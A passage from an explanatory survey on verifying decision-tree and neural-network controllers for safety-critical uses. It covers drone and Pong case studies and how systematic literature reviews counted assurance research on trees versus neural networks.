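If five drones started in independent random cells, two would share a cell in about 2.5 per cent of episodes, far more than the reported collision rate, so the experiment presumably excluded such starts. The trees also passed a requirement to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70 per cent, yet captured all targets in only 43.8 per cent of episodes. There are only three targets and both properties cover 200 steps, so both appear to describe the same event. The discrepancy casts doubt on the count of 16, though not directly on the safety results.

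Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and reported results for three of the five safety properties. The networks did slightly better than the trees on all three, and collided in 0.2 per cent of episodes. This simulation is better evidence of the networks' collision rate than the PRISM result, because it ran the networks themselves.

### Which controller the proof covers

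A proof about the tree applies to the controller in use if the tree has replaced the network and the mathematical model matches the real system. The proof does not cover a network that stays in control while the tree only describes it.

In the simplified Pong game, for example, the losing start that the solver found was a real fault in the tree, but the original network did not have it. Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. Repairing the tree and proving that it never loses did not change the network.

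A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If fidelity in use matches the 97.9 per cent measured in the test, the tree and the network disagree on about 756 of these. One wrong decision can cause a collision. Fidelity may also be lower in use, especially in situations that were rare in the test data.

### Whether disagreements can be harmless

Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells. At ten decisions a second, that would still be about 53 such disagreements an hour for each drone. The other disagreements are not necessarily harmless, because a bad move from three cells away can lead to a collision a few steps later.

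A team could instead try to bound the total effect. If the tree has a collision probability $\hat p$ and disagrees with the network on a share ε of decisions, the network's collision probability over *H* steps is at most

$$\hat p + H\varepsilon.$$

With the drones' figures, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. As Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge, this is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Fidelity would have to be at least 99.9965 per cent to keep the bound below the 1 per cent limit. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 86,000 independent test decisions in the conditions of use, with no disagreements.

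Confining disagreements to harmless states is more promising, but it requires a proof about the network. It is usually harmless for the network to stop the robot where the tree would continue, so the team needs to prove that the network never outputs "continue" where the tree outputs "stop". This claim is easier to check than the whole loop because it concerns only single decisions. The proof is feasible for a small network with two inputs, but for a large network it may be the kind of problem the team wanted to avoid by using a tree.

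The team could also install the tree's stopping rules as a guard. The proof about stopping would then apply to the system in use, because those rules would control when it stops.

An exact copy would remove the gap. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a neural controller into a tree that gives the same outputs, so a proof about the tree also covers the network. Other researchers verify the network directly. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extend predicate abstraction to calculate probabilities for neural controllers. Early reachability methods for networks often computed reachable regions much larger than the true ones, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), and this overestimate can make a safe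 controller look unsafe.

When a tree performs as well as the network, as it did in Pong, the simplest solution is to use the tree in its place. Doing this with the drone trees would have reduced performance, since they captured all the targets in 43.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 48.2 per cent for the networks.

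## What the literature reviews counted

Neural networks dominate the published research on assuring AI. In 2022 a group at the University of São Paulo surveyed that research and rated 144 papers as highly relevant. It named only two of these as explicitly about developing safety-critical AI with decision trees. Two is an undercount because the group searched for terms that safety engineers use, and much of the work on trees comes from computer scientists who use other words.

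### The São Paulo search

Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, carried out a systematic literature review, meaning one with a written search procedure that other people can repeat. They searched five databases on 26 August 2022, with no limit on how old a paper could be. A paper had to have three kinds of term in its title, abstract or keywords:

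- a safety activity or document, such as "safety analysis", "hazard assessment" or "safety case"
- a word for a systematic procedure, such as "method", "approach" or "framework"
- a term for AI, such as "machine learning" or "neural network"

The reviews excluded papers with words such as "drug", "earthquake" or "credit", which usually belong to other fields. They also left out preprints, which researchers post online before peer review.

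The search returned 5,090 different papers. Silva Neto and colleagues first sorted these by title, abstract and keywords, then read the most relevant group in full:

| Group | Papers |
|---|---|
| All papers found, without duplicates | 5,090 |
| Relevant to AI and safety | 978 |
| On assuring AI-based systems | 329 |
| Rated "high quality" | 144 |
| Of these, on neural networks or deep learning | 78 |
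| Of these, named as developing safety-critical AI with trees | 2 |

The 978 relevant papers fall into overlapping categories. In 487 of them, researchers used AI for a safety-critical function without evidence that anyone had assessed its safety, while 329 papers were about assurance. In 414, researchers used AI to analyse the safety of something else. For example, an expert system from 1993 built fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident.

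The figure of 329 includes marginally relevant papers, because Silva Neto and colleagues kept doubtful ones until they had read the full text. They then scored each paper from 0 to 6, and 115 scored 0 or 1, which meant weak relevance at best. About 66 of the 329 did not explicitly mention AI.

The 144 papers in the top group, labelled "high quality", scored 4 or more. The label is slightly misleading because the score reflects both how good a paper was and how much it contributed to the review's aims. A rigorous paper on a narrow question about trees could have scored low.

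### What the top papers were about

Of the 144 papers, 78 (54 per cent) were about neural networks or deep learning. Including reinforcement learning brings the total to 89. At most 65 papers dealt with AI or machine learning in general, and some of these also belonged to other groups.

Many methods in the general papers, and some in the papers on neural networks, work with any model. For example, a backup controller that takes over from a neural network could take over from a random forest in the same way. A team assuring a random forest can therefore use much more of this literature than the two papers on trees.

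About 9 per cent of the 144 papers dealt with what Silva Neto and colleagues call knowledge-based probabilistic models. The name suggests expert systems, but the group consists of methods for reasoning with uncertainty:

- Bayesian methods, including Bayesian networks
- Kalman and particle filters, which estimate the state of a system from noisy measurements
- Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence

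This classification has no separate group for rule-based systems, although the search terms covered them. The published percentages therefore do not show how much attention rule-based systems received.

### Whether there were really only two

One of the two tree papers is a study of retinal disease by Groza and colleagues, in which a decision tree is one of three learned models that supply competing arguments about a diagnosis. The other is *AI paradigms and AI safety*, a 2020 conference paper by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. Its subtitle describes a mapping of "artefacts and techniques to safety issues", so it is probably an overview of the field rather than an account of building a tree for a safety function. If so, only one of the two papers fits the description.

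Silva Neto and colleagues also discuss tree studies beyond the two they count. Nahata and colleagues trained trees and forests to predict collision risk for self-driving cars, which seems to fit the description at least as well as a tree that advises eye doctors. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested random forests that predict sepsis, though mainly to demonstrate a stress test that also works with other models. Bai and colleagues (2022) studied how to simulate rare events for neural networks and random forests. Even if all three papers are among the 144, the total rises only to five, or 3.5 per cent.

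The share of papers on older models rose in 2022, but Silva Neto and colleagues attribute most of the rise to three literature reviews that covered them. Rawson and Brito reviewed machine learning for predicting risks at sea, and Wen and colleagues reviewed data-driven methods for analysing the safety of industrial processes. Wang and Chung's *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems* is a general review of the subject. The first two are mostly about using AI to analyse risk. The rise is therefore weak evidence that researchers were developing new ways to assure trees.

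### Papers the search could miss

Suppose two teams each prove that the robot's repaired tree always stops when it should. One describes its work as "a method for the safety verification of a machine learning controller". The other writes that it "formally verifies a machine learning model against its specification". The search would find only the first paper, because the search terms include "safety verification" but not "formal verification".

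This is a problem for the literature on trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's first paper on the subject, *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, has none of the required safety terms in its title, and neither do the papers on Veritas, the clique method or the evasion problem. The search could find each of these papers only if its abstract or keywords contained a listed term.

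By August 2022, researchers had published at least nine papers or preprints on proving properties of trees, tree ensembles or tree controllers. Silva Neto and colleagues cite none of these nine among their 165 references. Some may still be among the 329 papers they reviewed, since the full list is in a separate technical report. But if the top group had included Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's work, Silva Neto and colleagues would probably have mentioned it alongside the other two tree papers.

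Leaving out preprints had a smaller effect, because most of these papers also appeared at conferences or in journals. The excluded words may matter more for rule-based systems. A paper about checking the rules for a cancer treatment would drop out if its abstract contained the word "drug", and so would a paper about hospital alerts. A study like Kumar's on earthquake damage would also drop out because of its subject.

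Silva Neto and colleagues had good reasons for a narrow search. They adjusted the terms until the number of papers was manageable, and a search for every paper on "verification" and "machine learning" would have returned many unrelated to safety. The result is a reasonable estimate of how often safety researchers wrote about trees, but not of how many methods exist for assuring them.

### A review that found the verification papers

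Wang and Chung searched Google Scholar and the Web of Science and found 3,087 papers, from which they selected 92. They included 11 preprints, and they searched for "reliability", "dependability" and "verification and validation" as well as "safety". One of the 92 papers was itself a survey. They sorted the other 91 by technique:

| Technique | Papers |
|---|---|
| Bayesian networks | 35 |
| Deep neural networks | 28 |
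| Other neural networks | 17 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 |
| Decision trees and random forests | 3 |

All three papers on trees are by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani and are about formal verification. Wang and Chung conclude that the use of decision trees in safety-critical systems is still at a preliminary stage.

Wang and Chung's choice of search terms may explain much of their finding that Bayesian networks and deep neural networks are the most widely used techniques. Each query combined one term from each of three lists, and the four AI terms were "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "neural network" and "Bayesian". Half of the possible queries therefore named either neural networks or Bayesian methods, and none named decision trees, random forests or expert systems. The two techniques they searched for by name account for 80 of the 91 papers.

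The gap in paper counts between Bayesian networks and trees also depends on which topics are included. Most of the 35 papers on Bayesian networks use them to analyse the reliability or safety of equipment, such as the valves that seal an undersea oil well. Wang and Chung list only two under verification and validation, one of which is Douthwaite and Kelly's work on the assurance of Bayesian networks. All three papers on trees are about checking the model itself. If only papers of that kind are counted, trees are slightly ahead.

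Silva Neto and colleagues criticise this review for including preprints and for treating reliability as part of its subject. The second criticism is fair, because a system can be reliable without being safe, and 16 of the papers on Bayesian networks are about reliability. But the broader search found work on trees that the stricter search apparently missed.

The two reviews have no tree papers in common. Timing partly explains this, because the study by Groza and colleagues appeared in September 2021, probably after Wang and Chung had finished searching. But timing does not explain why the later review omits Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's papers from 2018 and 2019. Because both reviews searched the same field, the lack of overlap suggests that neither list is close to complete.

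### Narrower reviews

Other reviews contain even less about older techniques, mostly because of how they define their subject. *How to certify machine learning based safety-critical systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2022) identified 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, more than twice as many as Wang and Chung reviewed from a much longer period. According to Silva Neto and colleagues, the 2022 review covers only machine learning in software, and its search terms for applications were limited to transport. This excludes hand-written rules and most medical uses of trees.

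Zhang and Li (2020) reviewed papers from 2011 to 2018 on the testing and verification of neural networks. Trees were outside the review's scope, so their absence is not evidence of how much research on them existed.

In *Artificial intelligence for safety critical system*, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues (2023) concentrate on industry and transport but cover systems from traditional functional safety to autonomous machines. They call the literature "vast and fragmented", and Wang and Chung also describe it as fragmented.

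The main differences between the reviews are:

| Review | Period covered | Subject | Main limit for older techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva Neto and colleagues | up to August 2022 | assurance of any AI | needs safety-process terms |
| Wang and Chung | about three decades | AI in safety-critical systems | search names only neural and Bayesian methods |
| Tambon and colleagues | 2015 to 2020 | certifying machine learning | excludes hand-written rules |
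| Zhang and Li | 2011 to 2018 | testing and verifying neural networks | excludes trees and rules |
| Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues | not limited to one period in its stated scope | AI safety engineering | concentrates on industry and transport |

It would be a mistake to add these counts together or read them as a trend, because the number of papers on trees in each review depends at least as much on the search method as on how much research exists.

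### Three waves of attention

Silva Neto and colleagues divide the history of AI and safety into three waves. The first began in the mid-1980s with knowledge-based systems for nuclear power plants. These systems looked for signs of a fault and reported them to human operators, who decided what to do. Researchers extended the idea in the 1990s, for example to risk assessment for the European Space Agency. They did little work on machine learning in this period.

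In the second wave, from the early 2000s, machine learning began to replace knowledge-based systems as the preferred technique. Researchers also started putting AI in direct control of equipment. This changed the assurance problem, because an operator can ignore bad advice from an expert system, but a controller acts on its own output.

In 2004, Kurd and Kelly began publishing work on a neural network for controlling a gas turbine. The network had to keep the engine from surging, overheating its blades or running too fast. Silva Neto and colleagues regard this as the first meaningful research on whether a safety-critical function built with AI meets its requirements. The network was a hybrid, in which experts defined the expected behaviour with fuzzy rules, which let a condition such as "the blade is hot" be partly true. Written rules were therefore still an important part of the assurance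 argument.

The third wave began in 2009 and became much stronger from 2016. Silva Neto and colleagues attribute it mainly to cheaper sensors and computing, which made deep learning practical. Wang and Chung also report a sharp rise in interest from 2015.

The dates of the waves are approximate. In their analysis of yearly counts, Silva Neto and colleagues describe two periods of growth instead, one from 2008 to 2014 and one from 2016. The first of these consisted mostly of papers that used AI without assuring it. Only the growth after 2016 is clearly about assurance:

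| Period | Papers on assuring AI-based systems |
|---|---|
| Before 1994 | none |
| 1995 to 2002 | none |
| 2003 to 2015 | at most 4 a year |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 1 January to 26 August 2022 | about 47 |

About 40 per cent of the assurance papers therefore appeared in the last 20 months of the search. Silva Neto and colleagues scale the 2022 figure up to 72 for the full year and call this a 10 per cent decrease from 2021, although a fall from 84 to 72 is 14 per cent. The fall may not be real, because databases often take weeks or months to list new papers.

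### The missing decades of rule checking

The zeros in the early years are misleading for knowledge-based systems, because relevant work already existed. Suwa and colleagues described their checker for the rules of ONCOCIN in 1982, and Nguyen and colleagues followed with CHECK a few years later. Rushby's report for NASA on assuring AI software dates from 1988, and Preece and colleagues set out the principles of verifying rule-based systems by 1992. The count is also zero for 1995 to 2002, but Preece's comparison of checking methods and two works by Fox on safety in AI systems date from that period.

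Most of these works are about assurance in the ordinary sense, since they give methods for finding dangerous faults before a system goes into use. But they mainly use the terms "verification", "validation", "consistency" and "completeness". Some are also reports or books, which the databases may not cover well.

The history of rule-based systems looks different depending on the search terms. In Silva Neto and colleagues' account, researchers first used these systems to give advice, and the assurance of AI became its own subject only after machine learning had become dominant. But the literature on rule checking shows that assurance research began in the early 1980s, when expert systems were still new. Later machine learning researchers could have built on this work, but safety engineers who search with modern terms may not find it.

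### Research since 2022

There does not appear to be a later review that repeats the São Paulo search or counts papers by technique in the same way. But research on trees has clearly continued. Since August 2022, researchers have published at least ten papers on proving properties of tree models or controllers, including five in 2026:

- Calzavara and colleagues in 2023 and 2024, on ensembles that are quick to verify
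- Schilling and colleagues in 2023 and Jain and colleagues in 2024, on tree controllers
- Ahmad and colleagues in 2025, followed by Varshney and colleagues and Naik and colleagues in 2026, on sensitivity
- Kumar, König and colleagues, and Farooq and Iqbal in 2026, on earthquake damage, retraining and drones

The lists contain nine papers from the years up to August 2022 and ten from the four years after, which does not prove that interest is growing. The two lists did not come from a fixed search, and recent papers are easier to find. Trees' share of the research may also have fallen, because work on other models may have grown much faster.

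The São Paulo group's review found no meaningful research on assuring AI that runs on programmable chips. The group later addressed this gap with its emergency brake made of two random forests.

### Why trees receive little attention

Even by a generous count, far fewer safety studies cover trees than neural networks. The simplest explanation is that safety researchers study whatever the rest of the field is using. Silva Neto and colleagues also give this explanation, saying that researchers choose neural networks and reinforcement learning because these can handle functions that are hard to specify precisely.

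Among the top papers, neural networks overtook machine learning in general as the main subject in 2020. Reinforcement learning rose from less than 6 per cent of the papers in 2019 to more than 38 per cent in 2022. More recently, much of the work on safety cases has turned to large general-purpose models. However, none of the reviews compares the share of trees in assurance research with their share in AI research as a whole, or with how often organisations use them. It is therefore hard to say whether safety researchers neglect trees or study them about as much as other AI researchers do.

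Another explanation is that much of the research is about vehicles that use cameras, and trees are poor at interpreting raw images. Four of the 15 earlier reviews that Silva Neto and colleagues discuss are specifically about self-driving cars. According to Wang and Chung, research on deep neural networks in safety-critical applications is mostly about classifying images.

This explains only part of the gap, because researchers have also concentrated on neural networks for tasks without images. Silva Neto and colleagues describe studies of neural networks in an insulin pump, a gas turbine and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A verification method proved the aircraft networks safe in 98.8 per cent of the tested settings and was inconclusive in the rest. These tasks have numerical inputs, so a tree might have been an alternative, although its sudden changes of output can be a disadvantage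 in a controller.

A third possibility is that engineers believe trees need no special methods. Wang and Chung call trees "transparent in nature", which could encourage that belief. Such an engineer would test and review a small tree like any other software, and would have no reason to publish a paper about assuring AI. Trees could then be common in safety-critical products but rare in the literature.

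This attitude is largely justified for a tree with four leaves, but not for a forest of 500 trees. Silva Neto and colleagues also argue that simple models need further research. They think there are few answers for trees, and that focusing on opaque models while this work is unfinished makes safety harder to achieve.

The evidence is strongest for the first explanation, and the second accounts for some of the gap. The third is plausible, but the reviews cannot test it because they count only publications. Researchers could test it by asking companies that have put trees into safety-critical products whether they treated the trees as ordinary software and what evidence their assessors accepted.
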